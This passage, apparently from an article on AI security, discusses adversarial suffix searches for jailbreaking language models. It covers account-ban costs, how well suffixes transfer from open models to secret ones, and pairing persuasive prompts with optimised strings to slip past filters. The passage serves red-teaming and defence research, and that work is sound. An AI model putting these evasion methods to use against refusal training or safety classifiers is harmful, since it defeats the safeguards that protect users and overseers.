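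The effort of a suffix search matters most for well-defended systems, where easier methods fail. An attacker who searches by querying the system risks losing accounts, but Gleave considers bans a weak defence at present because people can buy new accounts from resellers. He suggests requiring a deposit, for example $500, to make each ban more expensive. For the earlier example of a search that used up 3,300 accounts, the deposits would total as much as $1.65 million.

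Searching on an open model avoids the bans, but the suffix then has to transfer to the target model. Gleave said that gibberish strings still work, and that FAR.AI uses related optimisation methods when it tests models before release and for governments. But he thinks transfer from open models now works "a bit less well" because companies' training methods have grown further apart, which makes it harder to find a good stand-in for a secret model. He gave no figures, but his impression agrees with the low transfer rates that Hofer and colleagues measured.

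His team gets better results by combining methods. They start with a persuasive prompt that already works on a few requests, then use an automated search to make it reliable. The final prompt would contain both an argument and an optimised string, which would be harder for a filter to catch than a plain request followed by gibberish. If companies block the easy methods, I expect skilled attackers to use more of these combinations and most others to move to weaker models.

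Researchers could usefully test transfer by optimising suffixes on several recent open models and trying them on a current public system, with and without a persuasive prompt. Outsiders could measure how often the whole system fails. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could also run the test with their classifiers switched off, to see how many of the suffixes that failed against the whole system get past the model's refusal training.
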